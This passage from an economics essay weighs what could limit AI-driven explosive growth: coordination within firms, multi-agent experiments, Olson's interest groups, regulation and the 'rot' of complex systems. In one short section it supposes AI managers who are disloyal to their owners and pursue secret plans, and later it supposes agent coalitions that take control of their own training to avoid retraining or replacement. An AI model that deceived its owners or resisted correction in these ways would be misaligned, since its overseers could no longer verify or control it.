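The formula depends on K relative to N, not on K alone, which suggests a further problem. AI would increase the capacity of headquarters, but it would also run the branches, which could then change their products and prices much more often. If each branch produced ten times as much information, a headquarters with ten times the capacity would be no better informed than before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines could multiply the number of unexpected situations, but they still expect much more centralisation overall.

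### Disloyal copies and shared mistakes

Copies that agree with one another would avoid conflicting aims inside the firm, but they may still disagree with their owner. Dai's argument explicitly assumes that the AGIs want what the chief executive wants. Patel expects the conflict between managers and shareholders to get worse, because AI managers would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know no more than they do today.

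Disloyalty would also be harder to discover. Colleagues might report a dishonest human manager, but in *Superintelligence* the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that an AI system with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees. He counts this as an advantage for the system, which could pursue secret plans for a long time. Owners who couldn't verify their AI managers' goals would have to pay for outside checks or keep some decisions for themselves, and either would bring back some of the cost and delay that copying had removed.

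Identical agents may also make identical mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each have a 10 percent chance of missing a flaw in a design. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in one case in a thousand. If they are copies that miss the same flaws, all three will miss it in one case in ten. The firm can reduce this risk by using different models, but then it loses some of the shared aims and easy communication that copies offer.

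### Experiments with teams of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with small teams in 260 set-ups, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested four team designs. Independent agents worked separately, and the system simply joined their answers together. In centralised teams, a coordinator divided up the work and checked it. Agents in decentralised teams discussed the problem with each other, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with some discussion. Each team had the same total computation budget as a single agent.

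The table gives each design's change in success rate relative to a single agent:

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
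| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

On a sixth test, of command-line computer work, independent agents did 2 percent better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19 percent worse. Across all the tests and designs, teams did 0.3 percent worse than a single agent on average.

Whether a team of agents helped depended mostly on whether its members could work at the same time. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third studied the business, and a coordinator then combined their findings. To make an object in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the object, in that order. Splitting those steps among three agents left two with nothing to do. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time.

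Communication used a large part of the available computation. Per unit of computation, a single agent completed about three times as many tasks as a centralised team and five times as many as a hybrid one. In all but the smallest teams, doubling the number of agents roughly tripled the number of reasoning steps. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents, and the largest teams tested had nine.

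These results show the value of checking more clearly than the danger of using identical agents. Independent agents repeated one another's mistakes and had no way to correct them, while teams that checked their work made 23 percent fewer factual errors than single agents. In a small follow-up on web research, mixing different models did not help much. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model, and mixed teams without a coordinator scored 2 points higher.

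The experiment fixed the total computation budget, so each extra agent left less for the others, whereas a firm that adds workers usually spends more money too. The budget was also small, averaging 4,800 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and the models are now more than a year old. The experiment is therefore good evidence that splitting up a fixed amount of thinking often fails, but it provides little evidence of how much more a firm could do by buying additional thinking.

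*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams of agents building web applications and let total computation grow with team size. (*The Mythical Man-Month* is a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, known for arguing that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.) The number of tokens used per agent fell until teams had about eight agents, then rose. This measures how much computation the agents used, so larger teams might still be worthwhile if they finished sooner or built something better. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends judging a larger team by comparing what one more agent adds with what it costs, which is close to Coase's test for one more transaction.

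### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI has run a far larger team. About 10,000 of its AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If every agent worked throughout, the run took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent.

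The team was more than a thousand times larger than any in Kim and colleagues' experiments, so a very large team can succeed on at least one kind of task. Mathematics suits large teams unusually well because agents can try many approaches at once, and a proof checker can reject a mistaken step without the agents having to discuss it. Few company decisions can be tested so reliably. A new product may take years to succeed or fail, and by then nobody may be sure which decision was responsible.

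Only a comparison with a smaller team on the same problem could show how much the extra agents added. A thousand agents might have needed only a little longer, or they might never have finished. Live Science also reports a dispute over the method's origin. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents started with a promising method, their task was easier to divide than a search with no clear direction would have been.

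### One organisation or many

Dai thinks some countries may eventually put their whole economy under one AGI and outcompete those that don't. He admits that many Western intellectuals once wrongly expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets. Shah doubts that competition between countries would force others to follow, at least without a military threat, because an inefficient country doesn't go out of business the way an inefficient firm does.

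A single organisation would also lose an outside test of its plans. Patel, drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that internal planning can be more efficient than a market in the short run but needs profits and losses to show when it has gone wrong. To address this, Dai proposes keeping separate accounts for each division. That works less well if a division has no competitors, because its accounts can't show whether another supplier would have done the job better.

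A machine society could avoid these problems by remaining a market of many firms. Each firm could stop expanding once further growth became too hard to manage, and new firms could take up the remaining work. Human economies already keep growing this way while their older firms slow down, so coordination costs can hold back every large firm without limiting the economy as a whole.

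## Interest groups, rules and established firms

An economy can grow faster than its slowing firms only if new firms are free to take their business. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that stable societies gradually lose this freedom as unions, professions and trade associations win protection from change. These groups' aims conflict with everyone else's, much as departments' aims do inside a firm, but the groups have no common boss who can overrule them.

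### How interest groups accumulate

Olson began from his earlier work on why groups form. Suppose a country's steelmakers want a tax on imported steel. All of them would profit from it, including any that paid nothing towards the lobbying, so each is tempted to free ride by leaving the work to the others. If there are only five steelmakers, they can easily see who has not paid, and one large firm may gain enough to fund the whole campaign itself. Millions of steel users have neither advantage. *Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman, 2007), a review of research on the theory, describes how large groups usually have to offer members something extra, such as cheap insurance, or put pressure on people who stay out.

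A small group also has little reason to care what its demands cost the country. It gains from a policy whenever

R > sC

Here R is the income transferred to the group, C is the loss to the whole economy, and s is the group's share of total income. Suppose steelmakers receive 1 percent of national income, and the tax brings them $1 billion but costs the country $20 billion. Their share of the loss is $200 million, so their net gain is $800 million. They would support the tax until the total loss reached $100 billion. In a country of 330 million people, a $20 billion loss is about $60 each, too little to make most people organise against the tax.

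A group that lobbied for faster growth would bear all the costs of its campaign but receive only a small share of the benefit. Olson therefore expected groups that seek a larger share of income, which he called distributional coalitions, to outnumber groups that seek growth. Even small groups take time to form because they need leaders, contacts and trust, so a society acquires more of them the longer it stays stable.

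Coalitions slow growth by resisting new technology and by keeping workers and capital from moving to new industries, since both changes threaten their members' income. They also decide more slowly than a single firm would, because they have to bargain over crowded agendas. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) lists this slowness among the main implications of Olson's book. A war or revolution that destroyed the coalitions should therefore lead to fast growth if stability followed. Constant upheaval would not help, because it creates new opportunities to seize income.

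### Germany, Japan and Britain

Olson's best-known evidence comes from the years after the Second World War. Dictatorship and foreign occupation had broken up many old interest groups in Germany and Japan, and both countries then grew extremely fast. Britain, which kept its groups, grew slowly. A single British factory might have many unions, each with a monopoly over one craft, according to extracts from the book in Greenspun's *how rich countries die* (2009). Olson did not blame the British character, because Britain had been the world's fastest-growing country between 1750 and 1850. He also cited Peter Murrell's finding that Britain lagged West Germany by less in new industries, where groups had had less time to form.

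Catch-up growth could explain much of this. The war destroyed German and Japanese factories but left many of the skills needed to run them, and both countries could adopt American methods. Their fast growth, and their slowdown as they neared the technological frontier, would probably have happened with or without lobbies. Murrell's result is harder to explain this way because it comes from comparing industries within the same two countries.

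The United States fits the theory awkwardly. It has had no revolution or occupation since its Civil War, yet output per person grew slightly faster between 1929 and 2007 than between 1870 and 1929. If coalitions were accumulating throughout, either they did little harm or something else offset it.

### Tests across states and countries

Olson also compared American states, counting each one's age from its admission to the Union or, in the defeated South, from the end of the Civil War. Older states had more union members, and their incomes grew more slowly in the decades after 1945. But most of the states that were young by this measure were in the South and West, and people and industry were moving there for many other reasons.

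In *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age* (1988), Oates and Wallis repeated the comparison with data from the whole twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grow more slowly. Younger states also tended to have larger governments, the opposite of what Oates and Wallis thought Olson's theory implied.

Heckelman reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that the evidence generally supports Olson's theory, though far from universally. Of the 28 statistical studies he covered, 57 percent supported the theory, 18 percent had mixed results and 25 percent did not support it. But the sociologist Lane Kenworthy (2009), in *Are Interest Groups the Source of Our Economic Woes*, thinks supporting evidence is hard to find.

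Researchers disagree partly because they have no good measure of a group's power. Many count groups instead, but *Interest Associations and Economic Growth* (Unger and Van Waarden, 1999) argues that more associations need not mean more political influence, and presents evidence that associations can help an economy. The effect may also depend on how rich a country is. *Interest Groups and Investment* (Coates and Heckelman, 2003), which uses data on 42 countries, found that interest groups reduced investment in OECD countries but had a different effect elsewhere. Interest groups plausibly slow rich economies somewhat, but the evidence gives no reliable estimate of how much.

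### Tainter on complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in 1988 that societies can stagnate even if nobody is trying to take a larger share. According to Butterick's summary, *The collapse of complex societies*, societies become more complex by adding laws, officials and specialists. The early additions bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources and achieve less. A society then uses more and more of its resources to maintain what it already has. With little left in reserve, it may collapse after a war or natural disaster that it would once have survived.

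Tainter thought a modern country could not safely choose to become simpler, because its rivals would dominate it. He thought a new source of abundant energy could sustain complexity a while longer without making it more productive. Better software could make some tasks cheaper, but he doubted that research could replace whole institutions such as courts and armies.

AI that could do the work of judges and officials would weaken this last objection, but it might still not make government simpler. If legal work became almost free, both sides in a dispute could file far more documents, and legislators could pass longer laws without anyone struggling to read them.

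The theory is hard to test because complexity has no agreed unit. Tainter found it difficult to say whether industrial society had passed the point where returns start to fall. His argument gives a reason why growth might slow, but no way to predict when or by how much.

### What regulation costs

Several economists have tried to measure the cost of accumulated rules directly. Most of them estimate how output would have grown if the amount of American federal regulation had stayed at an earlier level:

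| Study | Measure of regulation | Period | Estimated cost (points of growth a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawson and Seater, 2008 draft | Pages of federal rules | 1949–2005 | about 1 |
| Dawson and Seater, 2013 | Pages of federal rules | 1949–2005 | about 2 |
| Dawson's update | Pages of federal rules | 1949–2016 | 1.4 |
| Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto, 2020 | Restrictive words, by industry | 1980–2012 | 0.8 |

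Dawson and Seater (2008), in *Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth*, counted the pages of the Code of Federal Regulations, which grew from 19,335 pages in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. They fitted an equation in which the trend in output depends on the number of pages and on tax rates, then used it to calculate the path output would have taken if the page count had never risen. A page count covers every federal rule, but it doesn't measure how strict a rule is or how firmly officials enforce it.

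By the time Dawson and Seater (2013) published the paper, their estimate had doubled. According to the John Locke Foundation's *How big is big*, it implied that American GDP in 2011 would have been $53.9 trillion instead of $15.1 trillion. That is hard to believe, because Americans would have been more than three times as rich, and no large country with lighter regulation has come anywhere near that income.

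The equation is also unstable. When *Regulation and Productivity Growth* (Dawson, 2020) added eleven years of data, the estimated effect on total factor productivity fell from nearly 2 points a year to 1. Regulation also now seemed to have worsened the slowdown of the 1970s, the reverse of the earlier estimate. Dawson acknowledges the risk of overfitting, in which an equation with too many adjustable numbers matches past data by chance. The original productivity equation had 23 such numbers and only 57 years of data.

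Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto measured regulation by industry rather than with a single national series, counting words such as "shall" and "must" in the rules for each industry. They then estimated how regulation affected investment in knowledge and how that investment affected growth. By their estimate, the economy would have been about 25 percent larger in 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level. The economist Menzie Chinn criticised an early version in Econbrowser's *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth* (2017). Actual output fell clearly below the model's predicted range only in 2008, so the estimated effect of regulation may actually be an effect of the financial crisis. Chinn also cites research suggesting that the quality of rules may matter at least as much as their quantity.

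McLaughlin and Wong (2024), in *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth*, used Olson's theory to measure how regulation affects states' growth. They compared states using only the differences in regulation that a state's age could predict, because slow growth might itself lead a state to cut its rules, which could distort a simple comparison. They estimated that 10 percent more restrictions reduced a state's growth by 0.37 percentage points a year, about a seventh of the average.

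This estimate also looks too large. The most regulated state in the sample had nine times as many restrictions as the least regulated, which would imply a gap in growth of about 8 points, but the fastest and slowest growth rates in the data were only 7 points apart. The method also assumes that a state's age affects growth only through regulation, whereas Olson thought that older societies suffer from unions and cartels too. The sample has just 77 observations, with at most two years for each state. A simple comparison of the same states found no significant link between regulation and growth.

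One way regulation might do damage is by discouraging people from starting businesses or changing jobs. Americans have done both less often for decades. If regulation were responsible, the decline should have been worst in the industries where rules multiplied fastest. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship*, found that rising federal regulation could not explain the decline.

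Tabarrok had considered it plausible that federal regulation was causing the decline in dynamism. In Marginal Revolution's *Federal Regulation Is Not the Cause of Declining Dynamism* (2018), he quotes the economist Michael Mandel, who compares rules to pebbles in a stream, where one makes no difference but a hundred can dam the flow. Comparing industries would miss part of this effect if one industry's rules also slowed other industries.

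Even by the highest national estimate, abolishing regulation would have raised American growth only from about 3 percent a year to about 5. Regulation may partly explain why rich countries have grown slowly, but abolishing it would not have brought them close to explosive growth.

Slower growth can also be worth accepting. Limits on water pollution raise a factory's costs but reduce costs for businesses downstream, and GDP largely leaves out the value of longer lives and cleaner air. Philip Trammell, who wrote the review of growth models with Korinek, said in an interview with Epoch AI that people tend to give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. Societies have spent a growing share of their income on medicine, for example. He added that this could reverse if new products were so desirable that people took more risks to get them. Rich countries may therefore be cautious partly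 because their citizens want them to be, and those citizens might want even more caution if AI made them much richer.

### Firms that are hard to copy

Established firms can slow growth without help from government. The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argue that ideas now spread more slowly from the most productive American firms to the rest. A leading firm has to keep innovating to stay ahead when rivals can copy it quickly. As copying becomes harder, the gap widens until some rivals stop trying to catch up, and the leader can then put less effort into innovation too.

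*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, argues that slower copying would explain several trends, including higher profit margins, more concentrated markets and fewer new firms. These trends could have other causes, so they do not prove that copying has slowed. The essay also cites research by Akcigit and two other economists, which found that market leaders are much more likely than other firms to have political connections and much less likely to innovate.

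AI could speed up copying, since a capable system can study a rival's product and work out how to make something similar. But a leading firm could also keep its best AI system and the data behind it to itself. Employees who move to competitors are one way knowledge spreads today, but in that case they would not take the knowledge with them.

### Innovations that come too fast

Copying can also happen too quickly. Trammell describes a limit on growth based on the economist Joseph Schumpeter's ideas. A company pays for research because it expects a temporary monopoly on the result, through a patent or a trade secret. If the next innovation arrives too soon, the monopoly ends before the company has recovered its costs. Investors who expect this won't fund the research.

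Ignoring interest, an innovation that costs F to develop and earns a profit of p each year has to last at least F/p years to break even. For example, an AI model that costs $10 billion to develop and earns $5 billion a year must stay ahead for two years. If a better model replaces it after one year, the developer loses $5 billion. Trammell sees signs of this problem in the market for language models, where customers quickly switch to whichever company leads. So far, this has not stopped developers from spending heavily on new models.

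Cheaper research would relax the limit. If AI cut the cost of the model in the example to $1 billion, the model would need to last only about two and a half months. A larger market would also help by raising the yearly profit. But if most of the cost is equipment, automating the researchers would change little. Simple versions of Schumpeter's model treat research as only spending on equipment, which Trammell considers too extreme. If he had to choose, he would put more weight on the standard model in which a shortage of researchers limits growth.

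Trammell also describes work by James Bessen and a co-author, who argue that research now adds less to output because new products increasingly take profits from earlier ones. His example is an online shop that spends billions to beat an existing chain but leaves customers only slightly better off. AI could make such contests much more expensive without making their results more useful.

This limit would apply to a machine society as long as competing firms paid for its research. Public funding or prizes could avoid it, and so could a single owner of the whole economy, who would benefit from every improvement, whichever product it replaced. Stronger patents protect innovators' profits, but they also slow the spread of ideas, which Akcigit and Ates want to speed up.

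### If people can still block AI

Erdil and Besiroglu consider three ways governments could slow AI's effect on the economy: restricting the largest training runs, limiting the data developers may use, and requiring human supervision in places such as hospitals and courtrooms. Training runs are fairly easy to regulate at first because they need enormous data centres, but better algorithms keep reducing the amount of computing required. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing needed for computer vision halves every 9 to 16 months. Even at the slower rate, a system that cost $1 billion to train would cost less than $6 million ten years later. Enforcing a ban would then take far more surveillance.

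Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble the control of nuclear weapons, which has been imperfect, more than the regulation of nuclear power, because AI offers such large economic and military advantages. They also point to England, which tried to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers evaded the bans from the 1780s until the government gave them up in the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation might delay explosive growth but is unlikely to prevent it.

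England was trying to keep a technology from other countries, so its example is weak evidence about countries that don't want to use a technology themselves. But one willing country might be enough for explosive growth to matter globally, because its economy could become larger than the rest of the world's combined within two decades. Other governments would have to accept its rise, join in, or stop it by cutting off trade or by force.

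Rules on how people use AI may last longer than rules on training it, because it is much easier to check whether a hospital employs human doctors than whether somebody has trained a model in secret. Such rules create legal bottlenecks. In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, reserving half of all tasks for people would limit the total gain from automation to fourfold.

Olson's condition, R > sC, suggests who would fight for these rules. A profession might earn 1 percent of national income and stand to lose all of it to AI. If its members could expect 1 percent of the gains from AI, they would do better to accept automation once the total gains exceeded current national income. If they owned no part of the machines, their share, s, would be close to zero, and they would gain from blocking AI however much it cost everyone else. Spreading the ownership of AI widely could therefore do more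 to prevent obstruction than promising faster growth.

### Weaker lobbies or stronger incumbents

AI could also deprive some interest groups of their income, as the Econlib article on the German tax code describes. If AI can prepare complicated tax returns for very little money, tax advisers lose customers and have less to spend on lobbying. Reformers could then simplify the code against weaker opposition. According to the article, the advisers will probably fight back before then, perhaps by persuading the government to reject any return that a certified professional has not approved. Taxpayers might also stop demanding a simpler code once software made the complicated one easy to deal with.

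The economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks AI could strengthen established firms. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025), he argues that breakthroughs come from many independent experiments, which concentrated power tends to prevent. The Soviet Union put the first man in space, but its centrally controlled microelectronics industry could not match Silicon Valley. Japan excelled at improving existing products but fell behind when the leading innovations moved to software. In the United States, regulators forced IBM to sell its software separately and broke up the telephone company AT&T, which made room for the firms that built the internet economy.

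Frey sees the opposite happening now. Large technology companies have been buying stakes in promising AI start-ups. Contracts that stop employees from joining competitors limit the spread of know-how, and established firms lobby for longer patents and licensing rules that keep others out. Even justified safety rules can have a similar effect, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more sales.

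Frey's evidence on market shares is mixed. In 2025 he wrote that Nvidia held about 92 percent of the market for the specialised chips used to train language models, and that Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI held about 70 percent of the commercial market for those models. Anthropic's revenue has since grown to tens of billions of dollars a year, so the lead in language models has been much easier to challenge than the lead in chips. Frey's historical cases also involve human planners who lacked local knowledge, a weakness that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to reduce. But even a well-informed monopoly has little reason to fund an experiment that would make its own product obsolete.

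### Coalitions of machines

In an economy made up mostly of machines, people might still make the laws and own the companies. AI agents that only served their owners would then lobby on their behalf, and Olson's coalitions would continue with more capable staff. This would change if AI agents owned property or pursued their own aims.

Such agents could probably organise more easily than people. Copies of one model might already share aims, and they could negotiate in seconds and keep exact records of who contributed. Free riding would be harder, and groups that take people decades to build might form within days. A machine society could then suffer from Olson's problem almost from the start.

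Easier organisation would also make larger groups possible, and large groups have less reason to support wasteful policies. Under Olson's condition, a coalition with 1 percent of total income gains from any policy that costs the economy less than $100 for each dollar the coalition receives, while a coalition with half of total income gains only if the cost is below $2. A few very large coalitions of agents might therefore protect growth better than thousands of small ones, though they could still treat outsiders badly.

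Replacing AI workers would also provoke less resistance than replacing people. A steelworker who loses a job to new technology may never earn as much again, and so has reason to resist it. An AI agent could learn different work, or its owner could run another program on the same chips. The owners of chip factories, power stations and land would still have something to lose, because they could not easily put those assets to another use.

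Olson thought that clearing away old coalitions took war or revolution. Whoever controlled the training of AI agents could break up a coalition of them by retraining or replacing its members, unless the coalition had already gained control of the training.

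## Systems that become harder to change

Olson's coalitions resist change because their members would lose income from it. Robin Hanson thinks that complex systems also become harder to change even when nobody inside them objects. They adapt to new circumstances by adding dependencies between their parts, and each dependency makes the next change harder. Eventually it is easier to replace the whole system than to fix it. Hanson calls this rot, and he sees it in software, legal codes, firms, empires and living things.

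### How adapting creates dependencies

Hanson, who worked as a software engineer for nine years, thinks people understand rot best in software. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Rot*, a podcast conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he begins with modularity, which means building a system from parts that depend on one another as little as possible. A car designer can then change the windscreen without touching the brakes. But when a program has to serve a new kind of customer or run on a new kind of computer, programmers usually have to make matching changes in several parts at once. Afterwards, anyone who changes one of those parts has to change the others too, so the program is harder to modify even though nothing has worn out.

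Callard asked why programmers don't stick to changes that don't require matching changes elsewhere. Hanson had no good answer, beyond saying that people who write a lot of software see it happen. One of Callard's examples suggests a reason. She used to carry a spare laptop battery and swap it in at coffee shops. Apple later built the battery into the machine, which made the laptop smaller but meant she could no longer swap batteries. Parts that fit closely together often work better today, so designers have a reason to add dependencies even if the product will be harder to change later.

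A simple model shows when replacement pays. Suppose the first change to a new system takes one day of work, each later change takes d days more than the one before, and building a replacement takes R days. If the owners replace the system after every N changes, the average cost of a change, including its share of the replacement, is about

1 + dN/2 + R/N days.

The average is lowest when N = √(2R/d), where it equals 1 + √(2Rd). If R is 200 and d is 0.01, for example, the owners should replace the system after 200 changes. The average is then three days per change, three times what it would be in a system that never rotted. Engineers can delay replacement by refactoring (simplifying a program's structure without changing what it does), but Hanson thinks refactoring becomes less effective with repetition.

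### Hanson's cases and exceptions

Laws have to fit together as the parts of a program do. If a rule on pay has to match a rule on travel expenses, legislators can't safely change one alone. Hanson says that 150 years ago, before the law acquired so many tests and distinctions, most people could go to court without a lawyer. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he treats the Roman emperor Justinian's simplification of the legal code as a kind of refactoring. Firms also develop their own procedures as they grow, until, for example, the marketing department relies on the factory working as it always has. Hanson connects this with the finding that older firms grow more slowly. His other examples include empires, which rise and fall, and human brains, which know more as they age but learn new things less easily.

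A beetle species that adapts closely to one desert does well there but would struggle in a jungle. Beetles that live in varied conditions stay more general and give rise to more later species. Such generalists are Hanson's main exception, because they have kept adapting for eons without losing the ability to adapt. He doubts that evolution found an easy way to prevent rot. He thinks it more likely that the surviving species kept giving up a lot to stay adaptable, and that the species that didn't died out.

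Other exceptions are easier to explain. Decades-old software for calculating with matrices (grids of numbers) still works because mathematicians have no reason to redefine a matrix. Industries with many competing firms keep innovating because new firms replace those that slow down.

Hanson's essay *What Makes Stuff Rot?* describes how a competitive field often improves over time while each competitor in it rises and then falls. This pattern fits his cases, but competition could produce it without any rot. If new firms start with better methods and customers move to them, the industry improves and the old firms disappear, even if they never got worse. Evidence for rot therefore has to show that a system itself became harder to change.

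A system without competitors can also decay for a long time before anyone replaces it. Hanson's examples are armies, which often fight badly after a long peace, and government agencies, whose performance is hard to judge because there is little to compare them with.

### Linux and other long-lived software

Some old software has become more adaptable with age, as the computer scientist Daniel Lemire argued in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015). Linus Torvalds wrote the core of the Linux operating system for one type of personal computer. It now runs much of the internet and is the basis of Android phones. By 2015 it had more than 20 million lines of code, far more than any one person could remember, written by over 14,000 programmers. They could manage it because a programmer usually needs to look at only a small part of the code, such as the few thousand lines that control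 the sound chip when fixing a sound problem.

Lemire argues that updating a program need not damage it. If it did, heavily modified programs such as Linux should age faster than rarely modified ones, and he believes they age more slowly. He accepts that programs fail when nobody updates them, and that rushed work leaves "technical debt", flaws that make later work harder.

Hanson replied in *Why Does Software Rot?* by distinguishing content from architecture. Content is whatever engineers can add or change without disturbing the rest of a system, and architecture is everything else. On this view, Linux could grow so large because its architecture suited a stable problem. An architecture becomes harder to change as programmers fit more content to it, so a sufficiently different problem forces them to start again. Both men discuss the companies that have replaced Oracle's old database software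 with newer products. Lemire says the old software has not become worse, while Hanson says its architecture no longer fits the task.

The reply is a substantial concession, because it means that a system can improve for decades as long as its basic design suits its purpose. It is also hard to test, because Hanson could classify whatever changed in Linux as content after the fact. But Linux is one of the most successful programs ever written, so although it shows that programmers can keep a large system adaptable, it is weak evidence of how often they do.

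Lemire wanted a way to measure a program's age. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, come close to providing one. They followed 806 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had adopted an AI coding tool and 1,380 similar projects that had not. Across both groups, with the size of the program held fixed, doubling the complexity of the code reduced the number of lines that programmers added the next month by about 39 percent. (The paper gives 64.5 percent, but by its own coefficient that is the gain from halving complexity.)

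This supports Hanson's claim that accumulated complexity makes later work slower, but it doesn't show that complexity has to accumulate. A month spent deleting bad code would count as slow progress. Half of the projects using the AI tool were also less than 18 months old, and half had no more than three contributors.

### Ageing states

Hanson also cites evidence from history. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues applied survival analysis, a method for studying deaths and mechanical failures, to premodern states. Their main database covers 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). A state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. A second database of 291 political units gave similar results.

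An adult's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, so very few people live past 100. The risk for states, by contrast, stops rising, so a few last much longer than the rest. An earlier study of 42 empires found that age had no effect on their risk of collapse, and listed companies show the same pattern. Size seems to offer little protection. Most of the nearly 700 large political units in *Cliopatria*, a database covering 3400 BC to the present, lasted only a few centuries, and so did the very largest.

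The rise in risk could partly reflect missing records. A state that collapsed within ten years is less likely to appear in a historical database than one that lasted a century, so young states may look safer than they were. The dates are also uncertain. An "ending" can mean anything from a new ruling elite to the loss of government and writing.

Even if the effect is real, it may not be rot in Hanson's sense. Scheffer and colleagues list growing complexity as one possible cause, along with environmental damage, inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population. Only growing complexity closely matches Hanson's mechanism. The study also measures survival, not growth, so a state could have become richer until the year it fell.

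### Neural networks that stop learning

AI systems can lose some of their ability to learn. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, then repeated this with new pairs until it had trained on 2,000. Accuracy on new photographs fell from 89 percent on an early pair to 77 percent on the last, about the same as that of a much simpler linear network. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting earlier pairs because the network became worse at learning new ones.

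Dohare and colleagues also found a method that appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely. After each training example, it resets a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random starting values.

Those networks were tiny by current standards. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, repeating the cycle many times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a fixed amount of Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. In the larger models, practice with other languages helped at first, but eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The slowdown was so small that differences between the languages often hid it.

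Larger models kept their plasticity for longer, though less than in proportion to their size:

T = 1.3 × 10^−5 × P^0.827

P is the number of parameters, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks a model can train on before its learning begins to slow. A model ten times as large can train on about 6.7 times as many tokens before that point. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters, which fits an earlier finding that models of that size became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion. It gives over 500 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters, but that model would be 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment. If the formula holds that far, loss of plasticity may matter little in a single training run but much more for an AI worker that keeps learning for decades.

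Networks seem to lose more plasticity when their tasks change suddenly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) moved networks gradually from one task to the next, for instance by mixing data from both, and the networks lost much less plasticity. Their explanation is that a network can keep up with the best settings for a task if those settings shift a little at a time, but may get stuck with poor ones after an abrupt change. A steady environment doesn't remove the problem, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found it in three small models trained on a constant mixture of languages. Explosive growth would expose AI workers to more abrupt changes, though developers could make these more gradual by mixing old and new training data.

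Nobody yet knows why networks lose plasticity. In one of the language models, more than 95 percent of the units in one layer had become almost inactive, but the model that lost the most plasticity showed no steady build-up of inactive units. The outcome resembles rot, since a system that has learned a lot becomes less able to learn more, but the experiments don't show that dependencies between parts are the cause.

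An owner could also avoid the problem by saving a copy of an AI worker while it still learned easily and returning to that copy later. Hanson has suggested something similar for emulated human minds, which he guessed would become fragile after a few centuries of experience. The restored copy would lack anything the worker had learned since then but not written down. The worker's notes, and the code and procedures that AI workers share, could also become harder to change.

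### AI-written code and cheap rewrites

AI coding tools may add complexity faster than people do. A study by He and colleagues examined projects that had adopted Cursor, a program in which AI agents write and edit code. The number of lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Code complexity rose by about 42 percent and stayed high. Part of that increase came from programs getting larger, but Cursor made code about 9 percent more complex even for programs of the same size.

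By the earlier estimate, 42 percent more complexity would slow the addition of new code by about 22 percent, which is far too little to cancel the initial gain. He and colleagues suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Consistent with this, projects added code faster in months when developers were still adjusting the tool's settings. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and AI agents have improved so much since then that the results are a poor guide to the code they write now.

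AI could also make it much cheaper to rewrite software from scratch, since the old program already defines most of what the new one has to do. Frequent rewrites were possible even when people wrote the code. Hanson says in Minds Almost Meeting that Google rewrites basically all of its software every three years. If AI agents did most of that work, smaller companies could afford to rewrite their software that often, and large ones could do it more often.

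The replacement model shows how these two effects of AI could combine. The numbers are only illustrative:

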